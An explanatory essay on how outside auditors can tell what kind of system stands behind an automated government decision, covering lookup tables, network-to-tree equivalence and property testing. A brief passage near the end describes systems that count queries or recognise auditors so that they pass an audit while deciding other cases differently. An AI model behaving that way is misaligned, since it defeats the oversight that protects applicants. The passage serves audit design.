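# Telling rule-based systems, smart contracts and machine-learning models apart from the outside, and why it matters for oversight

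## What can stand behind an announced "AI" decision-maker?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a clerk or an official would otherwise make, such as who gets a benefit, a loan, a visa or a public contract. Governments have done this for decades, mostly with rules that programmers wrote by hand. Many now also use systems that learn from data, and organisations tend to announce all of these systems as "AI". The organisation that runs such a system and describes it to everyone else is its *operator*. Applicants, journalists, auditors and courts often face a *black box*, a system whose inputs and outputs they can observe but whose inner workings they cannot.

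The label "AI" is little guide to how a system works. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort government systems into five classes, from hand-coded rules to agents. They deliberately leave "AI" undefined because widely cited papers have used the word for all five. The label causes problems for specialists too. Of the recent, highly cited papers they reviewed, 31% motivated their work with one type of system but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system studied could support. Legislators have written their own definitions because they have to decide which systems a law covers.

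### One applicant, several systems

A hypothetical hardship grant has a one-sentence policy: the office pays if monthly income is below 1,500 and the applicant either has a child or pays rent above 700. An applicant who earns 1,450, has no child and pays 720 in rent qualifies through her rent.

A *rule-based system* applies conditions that someone, usually a person, wrote down explicitly. For this grant the whole of it fits in four lines:

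```
if income < 1500 and (has_child or rent > 700):
    pay()
else:
    refuse()
```

Our applicant passes the income test, fails the child test, passes the rent test and gets paid. Real rule sets are far longer. In 1986 Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) treats this as the founding work of the field. A scripted chatbot is also rule-based, though it may sound friendly. It matches keywords or menu choices to replies that somebody wrote in advance, and it has not been trained on any data. It would ask the applicant about her income, children and rent, run the same tests, and print one of two prepared messages.

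A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Every computer that maintains the ledger executes the program and gets the same result. In Solidity, a common language for such programs, the test looks like this:

```
function eligible(uint income, bool hasChild, uint rent)
    public pure returns (bool) {
    return income < 1500 && (hasChild || rent > 700);
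}
```

This is the same rule written in a different syntax. The smart contract is new in where it runs and in its ability to hold the grant money and release it without a clerk. Someone still has to supply the applicant's income, 1,450 in this case.

A *machine-learning model* gets its behaviour from data: a fitting procedure adjusts its numbers, or its structure, until its outputs match a set of examples. A trained *classifier* is a model of this kind that sorts cases into classes, here "pay" and "refuse". Nobody gives it the policy. The office supplies some thousands of old applications together with what caseworkers decided, and the procedure looks for weights that reproduce those decisions. With logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the outcome might be (the numbers are made up):

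score = 12 − 0.01 × income + 3 × (1 if the applicant has a child, otherwise 0) + 0.004 × rent

The office pays when the score is above zero. Our applicant scores 12 − 14.5 + 0 + 2.88 = 0.38, which the model converts into a 59% probability of "pay", so she gets her grant again. A parent who earns 1,520 and pays 700 in rent scores 2.6 and also gets the grant, although the policy excludes everyone at 1,500 or above. This model has no cutoff at 1,500, so a child and a high rent can make up for 20 too much in income. A more flexible classifier would follow the written rule more closely, but would also learn whatever habits the caseworkers had.

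A *large language model* (LLM) is a machine-learning model trained to continue text, which people use to converse, judge or act. The office would paste in the policy sentence and the applicant's letter and ask for a verdict. The model would probably output that she qualifies because her income is under the limit and her rent is over 700. It doesn't need a structured form, as the script does. If another applicant writes that his daughter stays with him at weekends, someone has to tick a box before the script can process his case, while the LLM determines from the letter whether that counts as having a child.

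An LLM should do well on a rule this simple. Simpson and colleagues found frontier models fully accurate on 43 cases about the English-language requirement in UK immigration law. Nested exceptions ("required unless B, unless C overrides B") were harder. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented statute on certifying spacecraft, and ten further attempts at each of the seven failures produced no correct answers. By April it was getting most of those seven right, under the same model name and with no announcement. The paper comes from Aethis, a company with a rival product to promote, and scores like these date quickly. The unannounced change matters more to an outsider than the scores, because it shows that a system can start giving different decisions while its name stays the same.

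LLMs already sort real grants, sometimes with much less guidance than a policy sentence. In spring 2025 two staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, listed grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, should cancel. The federal judge McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how one of them gave ChatGPT short project descriptions with a fixed prompt, which asked whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and required a yes or no with a brief reason. The staff member did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The agency's acting chair, whose signature was on the termination letters, received the results merged with ratings by the agency's own staff. He did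 not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

An unannounced AI can act under a person's name, and operators have also been accused of the reverse, presenting human work as AI. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud for telling investors that AI completed its users' purchases when contractors in the Philippines and Romania did the work. The indictment puts the true rate of automation at "effectively zero percent", according to Morris (2025), *A tech CEO has been charged with fraud*. Earlier press reporting, quoted in Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud*, said people handled between 60 and 100 percent of transactions in 2021. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* ("AI washing" means overstating one's use of AI) points out that the indictment also mentions bots, so even the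 alleged fake combined human work with automation. Governments have staged AI too. Before Albania had its "AI minister", Diella, Romania had an "AI councilor", Ion, whose live dialogue with the prime minister was staged, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*.

*Hybrid systems* combine several of these components, and the order matters. An LLM can read the applicant's letter, extract income, children and rent, and pass the values to a rule script. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) traces this design to a 2023 proposal by Holzenberger and Van Durme, who wanted to save people from translating each case into logic by hand. In the Aethis product, the LLM instead drafts the rules from the legislation ahead of time, and a solver, a program that checks logical constraints, applies them to each case.

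Hybrids also develop in stages. Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines in the Australian state of New South Wales, used an automated process to issue garnishee orders, which take money from a debtor's bank account or wages. In September 2018 it added a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people and exclude them. The model had learned from 250,000 customer files, according to the state Ombudsman, quoted in iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. In March 2019 the agency added a human sign-off. The staff member looked at a row of "traffic lights", most of them fixed conditions such as an age between 18 and 70 or a cut-off on the vulnerability score. If all were green, the reviewer approved the orders "without giving any specific consideration" to the individual files, the Ombudsman wrote in a passage that FST Media reproduces. Rules, a learned model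 and a person all had a part in each order, so an announcement that "AI" or "a human" made the decision would have been only partly true.

### Three questions that the word "AI" runs together

A system's *decision function* fully describes what it decides by pairing every possible input with an output. For the grant, it pairs every combination of income, children and rent with "pay" or "refuse". The script and the smart contract above have the same decision function, but the classifier has a different one, as its decision for the parent on 1,520 shows.

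The *implementation* is the mechanism that computes the answer. It could be a few comparisons on one server, the same comparisons on thousands of machines, a weighted sum, a neural network, or a contractor with a spreadsheet.

*Where did the logic come from?* Somebody may have written it, or a procedure may have learned it from data.

A *decision tree*, a branching series of tests that ends in a decision, can be written by hand or learned from data, and a learned tree can still be readable. People tend to assume instead that if-then tests are written by humans and that learned systems are opaque. For the grant, the tree first tests whether income is below 1,500. If it is, the tree checks whether there is a child; if not, it checks whether rent is above 700. A policy officer could draw that on a whiteboard. Simpson and colleagues report that governments in New Zealand, France and Germany have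 backed tools that legislative drafters use to build such trees by hand.

An algorithm could also build the same tree from past cases, by trying possible splits and keeping those that best separate parents who were paid from those who were refused. The result might differ slightly from the policy, which would hint that the tree was learned. Suppose the highest income in the records among parents who got a grant was 1,492, and the lowest among those who did not was 1,506. Many algorithms put the cut halfway, at 1,499, and the learned tree then refuses a parent with an income of exactly 1,499, whom the policy would pay. If the two incomes had been 1,494 and 1,506, the cut would be at 1,500 and this difference would not appear.

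*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that learns a decision tree from another system's outputs. LORE takes one decision, generates many artificial cases close to it, runs the black box on each, and fits a tree to the outputs. The tree is a *surrogate model*, a model trained to imitate a black box from its recorded outputs. In the paper's illustration, a jobless 22-year-old without a car is refused a loan of 10,000, and the tree gives the reason as age 25 or under, no job, and an amount above 5,000. No one wrote this rule, though it reads like part of a bank's rulebook. The method works the same way whether the black box contains a neural network, an expert's rules or some combination of the two.

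The Aethis design also complicates the third question. Its rules are explicit and its solver is deterministic, but an LLM drafted the rules, so they are both written and indirectly learned.

The kind of system matters mostly because different kinds go wrong in different ways and need different repairs. A wrong threshold in a script affects everyone it applies to in the same way, and one edit fixes it. A classifier can reproduce a caseworker's prejudice that no line of its code expresses, an LLM can change when its supplier updates it, and a hidden contractor reads the applicant's private papers. Under a test from Rystrøm and colleagues, a technical distinction matters when the two systems affect public values such as explainability or accountability differently, and researchers can otherwise ignore it. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) adds that formal methods, which prove mathematically that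 a program meets its specification, work only for rule-based systems. That is somewhat too strong, since researchers have proved limited properties of small neural networks. According to a footnote in the same work, theory does not yet support the intuition that rules give people more control. Rule-based systems can also do harm, as in Rystrøm and colleagues' example of a hand-coded rule that refuses benefits after six months without work and so may shut out women on maternity leave.

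### What an outsider may get to see

Often an outsider has only published decisions from other people's cases. California's social services department publishes its rulings on appeals over CalFresh, the state's food-assistance programme. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, drew 50 cases from that database and reconstructed the facts from the rulings because they could not get the original files. Such a collection covers only people who contested a decision, and it may well lack the most instructive comparison, between two near-identical applicants, one on 1,499 and the other on 1,500.

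*Free queries* remove that limit. A query is one input sent to a system to see its output. With enough queries, the outsider can vary the income figure in small steps across the threshold while keeping every other input fixed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, since it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object that queries do not show which subsystems a black box contains, and that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for only those cases. The two positions are compatible, because queries give good evidence about the decision function at the points tested but much weaker evidence about the implementation.

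Explanations go to the people affected by a decision. Counties in California must send each CalFresh applicant a notice giving the legal basis of the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla observe that this notice is often the only public justification, and stress that the process behind it may be predictive, rule-based or hybrid. A notice that reads "refused: income not below 1,500" could come from any of these processes.

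*Documents* can identify the kind of system outright if the operator chooses to disclose it, but they are the operator's own account. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers of algorithms in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), and the UK made its national recording standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section. Canada's federal register, the subject of *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), covers 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies, with entries on users, vendors, development status and capabilities.

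*Code or weights* come last, and their usefulness depends on the type of system. The grant script's code is its policy, so an auditor can read the policy directly, though Rystrøm and colleagues warn that thousands of intersecting rules can be impossible for anyone to follow. The equivalent for a neural network is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Casper and colleagues call full access to the weights "white-box" access, which lets an auditor trace the model's internal activity or retrain it to bring out dormant behaviour. They class source code, training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access, because an auditor can have either kind of access without the other. An LLM's weights don't contain the prompt that the grant office wrote, and that prompt may hold the entire policy. Anyone who receives a file of code or weights still has to establish that the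 operator runs that file.

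## Can questions and answers alone reveal how a system is built?

Suppose the grant office publishes no code or documents, only a web form that returns "pay" or "refuse" as many times as anyone likes. A patient outsider can learn a great deal about the office's decision function this way, but may not learn how it is implemented, because completely different mechanisms can give the same answer to every possible query.

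### One rule as a tree and as a network

The grant rule is small enough to show this in full. Its decision tree tests income, then children, then rent, and has four leaves, which are the endpoints that hold the decisions.

The same rule also fits in a neural network, which consists of simple units called neurons that add up weighted inputs. Here three neurons each output 1 or 0:

- h1 is 1 if income is below 1,500
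- h2 is 1 if the applicant has a child
- h3 is 1 if rent is above 700

A last neuron adds these up, counting income double, and pays if 2·h1 + h2 + h3 is at least 3. Three yes/no facts allow eight cases:

| h1 (income) | h2 (child) | h3 (rent) | 2·h1 + h2 + h3 | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse | refuse |
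| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | pay | pay |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | pay | pay |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | pay | pay |

The applicant with an income of 1,450, no child and a rent of 720 is in the sixth row. The two columns of decisions match in every row, so no list of queries can tell this network from this tree.

Replacing the weights 2, 1 and 1 with 2.3, 1.1 and 0.9 changes the sums but none of the eight decisions. The new weights are the sort a training procedure would produce, so the decisions don't even show whether a person chose the weights or an algorithm fitted them.

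The classifier described earlier paid a parent with an income of 1,520. One query about that parent is enough to prove that the office does not follow its published policy, but not that it uses a classifier, because an official could have typed the same scoring formula into a script as a points system.

### How far the equivalence goes

Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that for every feedforward network of ReLU neurons there is a decision tree that gives exactly the same output on every input. "Feedforward" means that signals pass through the network once, from input to output. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

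A made-up top-up payment shows why this is true. Two ReLU neurons compute it:

payment = max(0, 1,500 − income) − max(0, 1,000 − income)

At incomes of 1,500 or more, both neurons are off and the payment is zero. Between 1,000 and 1,500, only the left-hand neuron is on, and the payment is 1,500 minus income. Below 1,000, both are on, income cancels out, and the payment is 500. The network is therefore equivalent to a tree with two tests and three leaves, each holding a short formula. The fourth on/off pattern can't occur, because no income is both below 1,000 and above 1,500. Larger networks work the same way. For a given set of active neurons, the network reduces to a single linear formula, which holds in one region of the possible inputs. The equivalent tree tests the neurons one after another and stores each region's formula in a leaf.

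Such a tree may look nothing like one a policy officer would draw. A single test can combine all the inputs, such as "is 0.3 times rent minus 0.2 times income plus 90 above zero?" Researchers call trees with such tests *oblique*. The tree may also be enormous, and Villani and McBurney say that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, show how much smaller a network can be than an equivalent decision tree. They study networks whose output depends only on which neurons are on, and prove that these networks and oblique trees compute the same class of functions. A network with M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so 20 neurons can represent a tree with 1,048,576 leaves, and 300 neurons can represent one with more leaves than there are atoms in the observable universe. The network can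 be this much smaller when the tree's branches share weights. A tree whose tests are unrelated to each other allows no such reduction, and the general construction in the proof uses one neuron per test.

Lee and Jaakkola trained the networks because oblique trees are hard to train directly. In predicting properties of molecules, their approach did much better than existing methods for training such trees. The trained network can then be written out as a tree, so an operator can truthfully describe a system like this as either a decision tree or a neural network.

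Engineers have also converted networks that could be put to practical use. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) turned small networks for two standard control exercises, rocking a car out of a valley and balancing a pole on a cart, into exactly equivalent trees. Their algorithm leaves out branches that no input can reach, which keeps the tree to a manageable size. Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that the controller behaves as required, ran up to 21 times faster on the tree for the car and twice as fast for the cart. They suggest verifying the tree and running the network. An operator who did that would have two implementations of the same decision function and could swap them overnight. An outside observer might detect the swap from response times, but not from the decisions.

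As written, these proofs do not cover large language models. LLMs multiply internal signals together, and Villani and McBurney find that this produces higher-order formulas where plain networks have linear ones. A cruder argument does apply to LLMs, at least when the randomness in their output is switched off and the length of the text is limited. Any deterministic system with finitely many possible inputs has an equivalent tree that is just a list of every input with its answer. The tree tests the input character by character until only one possibility remains, and stores the answer there.

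### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a list to argue against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view is one way to read Alan Turing's test.

Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense, and a machine that stores them all. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. Each time the judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with all the sentences so far. In a smaller version, the programmers prepare one reply to each possible remark, and the conversations form a branching tree. Either machine would converse sensibly for the full hour. Yet it has, in Block's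 words, "the intelligence of a toaster", since programmers thought of every clever reply before the conversation began. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates that if there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, and people exchange about 100 sentences in an hour, there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's conclusion on other grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. An outsider who wants to know which mechanism is behind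 a form doesn't have to settle what intelligence is, and needs only the weaker premise that a table can reproduce the answers of something far more complicated.

For many official decisions, a lookup table isn't hard to build. A form with 20 yes/no boxes has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and storing one bit for each decision takes 128 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. An office could run a neural network once on every combination, save the answers, delete the network and use the file for all later decisions. The lookup table would give every applicant the same decision the network would have given.

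If the form instead accepts free text, and the office sends back specific and sensible replies to hundreds of unusual messages, an outsider can safely rule out a pure table, because no computer could hold it. But that conclusion depends on the limits of storage as well as on the replies. Block also points out that a machine with less storage might do as well as most people by combining a modest number of stored conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychiatrist by turning the user's own keywords into questions.

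### What a finite number of queries leaves open

Complete knowledge of the decision function would still leave the implementation open. In practice outsiders rarely have complete knowledge of the function either.

The classic result on this question comes from *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) by Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs. He studied machines with an internal state, where each input produces an output and may also change the state, and so affect later outputs. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have produced exactly the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

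Two systems built differently can give the same answers to every query an auditor sends. Suppose an auditor sends a grant form 10,000 queries and every answer fits the policy. The form could still be running a script that counts its queries, follows the policy for the first 10,000, and then refuses everyone without a child. Sending 20,000 queries would expose that script, but not one that switches after 20,000.

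Moore also showed that some finite experiment can determine a machine's behaviour if the auditor knows a limit on the number of its internal states and the machine can always get from any state to any other. The auditor has to get this limit from a source other than the queries.

A system without memory can't use the counting trick, but the number of possible decision functions creates a similar problem. The form with 20 yes/no boxes allows 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible profiles. A decision function assigns "pay" or "refuse" to each profile, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Each query about a new profile halves the number that fit the answers. After 10,000 distinct queries, 1,038,576 profiles remain untested, so 2^1,038,576 functions still fit every answer, a number with more than 312,000 digits.

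If the form has only 20 checkboxes and the office allows it, the auditor can ask about every possible profile in 12 days, at one query per second. With 40 checkboxes, this would take about 35,000 years. A real form also has fields like income, with thousands of possible values.

Nearly all of the surviving functions assign grants in a pattern with no more order than coin flips. It is reasonable to believe that no office would use such a function, but that belief is an assumption about offices and does not come from the 10,000 answers. Researchers who try to guess a model's family from its decisions also need an assumption, because they have to start from a short list of candidate families. Any conclusion an outsider draws about untested cases depends on an assumption of this kind or on some form of random sampling.

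### What random queries can establish

Sampling works well for checking one proposed rule. Suppose the auditor writes down the published policy, draws 10,000 profiles at random, and finds that the office's answer matches the policy every time. If the office departed from the policy in 0.03% of profiles, the chance of finding no mismatch in 10,000 draws would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of disagreement is below about 0.03%. When there are no mismatches, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. The calculation doesn't depend on what computes the answers or on the number of possible profiles, so it would be the same for 40 boxes as for 20.

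This is a strong result, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the office keeps to its policy. But 0.03% of 1,048,576 profiles is still about 314. Suppose the office secretly refuses everyone with one particular combination of 15 answers, whatever the other five are. That affects 32 profiles, and 10,000 random queries would miss all of them 74% of the time.

What the 0.03% measures also depends on how the auditor picks profiles. If every combination of boxes is equally likely to be picked, it is a share of possible profiles. Real applicants are not spread evenly over those profiles, and a few hundred profiles could account for a large share of applicants. An auditor who draws from real applications gets a figure for real applicants instead. The rule also has to be fixed before the auditor sees the answers, because someone who searches for a rule to fit 10,000 known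 answers can nearly always find one, for instance by listing all 10,000.

### Testing for a small decision tree

Often an auditor has no proposed rule to check, because the office says only that it applies "a few simple criteria" and keeps them secret. The auditor can still test whether *any* simple rule fits the office's answers. Computer scientists call this *property testing*.

*On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2021) defines a tree's size as its number of leaves, s, and its depth as the longest run of tests from top to bottom. The grant tree has size 4 and depth 3. For a chosen tolerance ε, a decision function is *ε-far* from a tree if the two disagree on at least a share ε of inputs. If ε is 1%, the test has to separate functions that some four-leaf tree computes exactly from functions that disagree with every four-leaf tree on at least 1% of inputs.

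For a form with 20 boxes, an auditor can check every possible tree with up to four leaves. A four-leaf tree has five possible shapes, 20 choices of box for each of its three tests, and two possible decisions for each leaf. This gives 5 × 20³ × 2⁴ = 640,000 trees, which a laptop can check one by one. (Smaller trees are included, since redundant tests can bring them up to four leaves.) The auditor sends about 1,630 random queries and rules out every tree that gets any answer wrong. A tree that differs from the office's decisions on 1% of profiles has about a 1 in 13 million chance of matching every answer, so even with 640,000 such trees, the chance that any remain is below 5%. If the office does use a four-leaf tree, that tree is certain to remain.

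Here the auditor asks only whether the decision function is close to one of these 640,000 functions. The answer does not identify the function among the 2^1,048,576 possibilities in the counting argument.

Brute force gets worse as the form grows. With 1,000 boxes there are 80 billion trees with four leaves, and the number of queries rises to about 2,800. Bshouty (2019), in *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations*, gives a method whose number of queries does not depend on the number of boxes at all. It exploits the fact that a tree with four leaves has only three tests, so at most three boxes can matter. With 1,000 boxes it goes roughly like this:

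1. **Sort the boxes into groups at random.** For three relevant boxes the method uses 18 groups, with about 55 boxes in each. The chance that two relevant boxes land in the same group is at most one in six.
2. **Find the groups that matter.** The auditor sends a random application, then sends it again with every box unticked except those in groups already known to matter. If the decision changes, at least one of the unticked groups must matter. By restoring half of the suspect groups at a time, the auditor can single out one group in about five queries. If a fourth group turns out to matter, no four-leaf tree can be computing the decisions, and the auditor rejects the claim. The search stops when a long run of random applications turns up no further change.
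3. **Check that each of these groups acts like a single box.** The auditor holds everything outside the group fixed and varies the boxes inside it. If the decision does not follow one box, ticked or unticked, the auditor rejects. There is no need to find out *which* of the 55 boxes it is.
4. **Compare with every small tree.** The auditor now treats each group as one switch, and checks on random applications that the three switches reproduce the original decisions. Three switches allow only 5 × 3³ × 2⁴ = 2,160 trees with four leaves. If one of them fits all the answers to a further batch of random queries, the auditor accepts. If none does, the auditor rejects.

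Bshouty's test passes a true tree of size s with probability at least 2/3, and fails a function ε-far from every such tree with probability at least 2/3. An auditor can make both errors as rare as needed by repeating the test and taking the majority verdict. The test takes about s/ε queries, times logarithmic factors, and Bshouty notes that known lower bounds leave almost no room to reduce that number. For the grant, s/ε is 4/0.01 = 400, but constants and logarithmic factors make the actual number of queries much higher.

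This figure assumes that the auditor gives every combination of boxes equal weight when measuring disagreement. A second version of the test weights combinations by how often they occur in real applications, and the auditor does not need to know those frequencies. The auditor needs a random sample of real applications in addition to the queries, and the number of queries rises to about s²/ε. This version is usually better for judging a grant office, because errors on combinations that never occur matter little.

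However, computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. For a tree with 30 leaves, a comparison like the one in step 4 needs about 15,500 queries, but there are about 10^66 trees to compare. Some algorithms are faster than brute force, but Bshouty still lists the time for decision trees as exponential.

Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon's tests are faster because they guarantee less. One of them distinguishes trees of depth d from functions that are far from every tree of depth d². For the grant tree, that means depth 3 against depth 9, and a tree of depth 9 can have 512 leaves. A tree in between, say with 100 leaves, may pass or fail. Another test, for trees of size s, leaves too wide a gap to be useful for small forms. With s = 4 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, it is only guaranteed to reject functions that are far from every tree with about 2^75 leaves. No such functions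 exist on 20 boxes, because a tree with 2^20 leaves can compute any function of them.

### What a pass or a fail proves

If ε is 1%, a pass is good evidence that some tree with s leaves agrees with the office on more than 99% of cases. It is no evidence that the office is running a tree, because the threshold network from the start of this section, the smart contract, the lookup table and a clerk who knows the policy by heart all pass exactly as often as the tree does. A deep network with millions of weights also passes if training brought it close enough to the four-leaf rule.

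The auditor learns more about the operator's claim from a fail. If the office says it runs a tree with four leaves and the test rejects repeatedly, the claim is almost certainly false. Still, a fail doesn't show that the office uses machine learning. For example, a handwritten rule might pay applicants who tick at least 10 of 20 hardship boxes. The rule is one line of code that anyone can understand, but as a decision tree it needs 352,716 leaves, because almost every way of reaching ten ticks requires its own branch. So this simple rule fails the test for small trees, while a neural network can pass it. The test measures how complicated the decisions are when written as a decision tree, not how the system came to make them or what it consists of.

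### Conditions that the office controls

All of these guarantees assume that the form computes one fixed function of what the auditor enters. That assumption fails if the office looks up applicants in a tax register, because the decision then depends on data that the auditor did not enter and perhaps can't see. Bshouty's test also assumes that the auditor can tick boxes in any combination. This isn't possible if the boxes stand for income bands, because anyone who earns less than 1,490 also earns less than 1,500. Brute force on a random sample of real applications avoids this second problem because it doesn't need artificial profiles.

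The function must also stay the same throughout the test. In spring 2026, Simpson and colleagues recorded an unannounced change in Claude's answers. That change would have ruined any test under way at the time by mixing answers from two functions. Randomness also causes trouble, because an LLM that samples its words can grant an application in the morning and refuse the identical letter in the afternoon. The auditor can detect this by sending the same query several times, and can then estimate how often each letter succeeds, but this takes many more queries.

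Memory is harder to detect. Moore's counting script is contrived, but a more realistic example is a fraud filter that becomes stricter after a burst of near-identical applications. An audit looks much like such a burst. Spreading the queries over weeks and many accounts helps with that kind of filter, but not with a system whose trigger the auditor has no reason to suspect.

Finally, the office must treat testers like everyone else. The answers cannot confirm this, because a system that recognises an auditor can give that auditor flawless answers and decide all other cases differently. Casper and colleagues' warning about developers who know the test cases applies here too. The best an outsider can do with queries alone is to make them hard to recognise, for instance by recruiting ordinary applicants and collecting the decisions they receive.

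## How well can a classifier's type be guessed from its decisions?

An auditor cannot tell apart two systems that always give the same answers, but real systems seldom agree on everything. A decision tree and a neural network trained on the same past applications will disagree about some applicants, and the pattern of disagreement gives a moderately strong hint about which is which. In a 2025 test with eleven types of learned model, the best method identified the correct type about half the time.

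### The shapes that models draw

Take only the childless grant applicants and plot their incomes against their rents. The written policy pays those with income below 1,500 and rent above 700, which is a rectangle with edges parallel to the axes. An ordinary decision tree always produces edges like these, because each of its tests involves a single input. (The oblique trees of the previous section are the exception.)

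The logistic classifier's boundary is a slanted line instead. For a childless applicant, the classifier pays when income is below 1,200 + 0.4 × rent. The income cut-off is therefore 1,520 at a rent of 800 and 1,600 at a rent of 1,000, whereas the policy's cut-off is 1,500 at both. A neural network's boundary can be curved as well as slanted.

So an auditor can learn something about the classifier's type by finding the income cut-off at several different rents. If the cut-off rises steadily with rent, the classifier is unlikely to be a small decision tree. A large tree is still possible, because it can approximate a slope with many small steps, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, can make the steps even smaller. A person could also have written a rule that produces the slope, since means tests commonly deduct part of the rent from income.

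Models differ most where they had little training data. Suppose the old applications include nobody with a rent above 1,500, and the auditor invents a childless applicant with an income of 2,100 and a rent of 2,500. The logistic formula applies the same slope to the higher rent, gives a score of 12 − 21 + 10 = 1, and approves the payment. A tree that learned to refuse childless applicants with incomes above 1,500 still refuses them at any rent.

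Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Family and Prejudice*. They trained 65 variants of common machine-learning techniques on each of 75 public datasets, then compared the models' answers on artificial cases. They drew each input separately, ignoring how inputs go together in real life, so many cases were odd combinations of the kind just described. Then they grouped the techniques by how often their answers agreed.

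The result was 18 behavioural families, which only partly match the textbook ones. Standard neural networks formed one group, close to the linear models. Two well-known tree-learning algorithms, C5.0 and J48, formed another, in a different branch. But a third tree algorithm, CART, was grouped with an ensemble method, and radial basis function networks, which are also neural networks, were far from the other neural networks. When the researchers used only datasets with two possible answers, such as "pay" or "refuse", some support vector machines (a different technique) joined the neural networks. A classifier's decisions can therefore point to a group of techniques that behave alike, but those techniques may have quite different names and work in quite different ways.

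The odd cases that best tell models apart are also the easiest for an office to notice. An application form may reject such a case, for example a rent higher than the applicant's income. If an auditor recruits ordinary applicants to avoid detection, they can't supply these cases.

### Eleven types to choose from

Five years later, the same group tested identification directly in *Cracking black-box models* (2025). For each of 25 datasets, they trained one black box from each of 11 families, 275 in all. They sent each black box 100 random queries per input feature, so the grant form, with its three inputs, would have received 300. They then trained 11 surrogate models on the recorded answers, one per family, and checked which surrogate imitated the black box best.

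One of their two measures of imitation was *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters when one answer is common. Suppose the office and a surrogate each refuse 90% of random applications. If both refused at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91% of applications, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The other measure used differences in probabilities instead of final answers.

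Picking the family of the most similar surrogate was right about 31% of the time with either measure, compared with 9% for guessing. This method is weak because a flexible model can imitate nearly anything. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) uses neural networks to copy random forests and boosted trees, and *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) does the reverse, extracting decision trees from BERT-type language models.

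The group did better by treating all the surrogates' scores as a profile. They trained a second-level classifier, or meta-model, on black boxes of known type to recognize which profile goes with which family. This raised accuracy to 40.7% with one measure, 45.5% with the other, and 50.5% with both.

An outsider at the grant office probably doesn't care about most of the eleven distinctions. Mistaking one linear method for another does no harm if the question is whether the office runs a readable tree or a neural network. The study's final confusion matrix, which sets true families against guesses, has 25 black boxes of each kind. Grouped a little, the rows for trees and networks look like this:

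| True type | Guessed tree | Guessed ensemble | Guessed network | Guessed MARS | Guessed linear model | Guessed other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 12 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Neural network | 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

("Linear model" here covers generalised linear models, logistic regression and partial least squares.)

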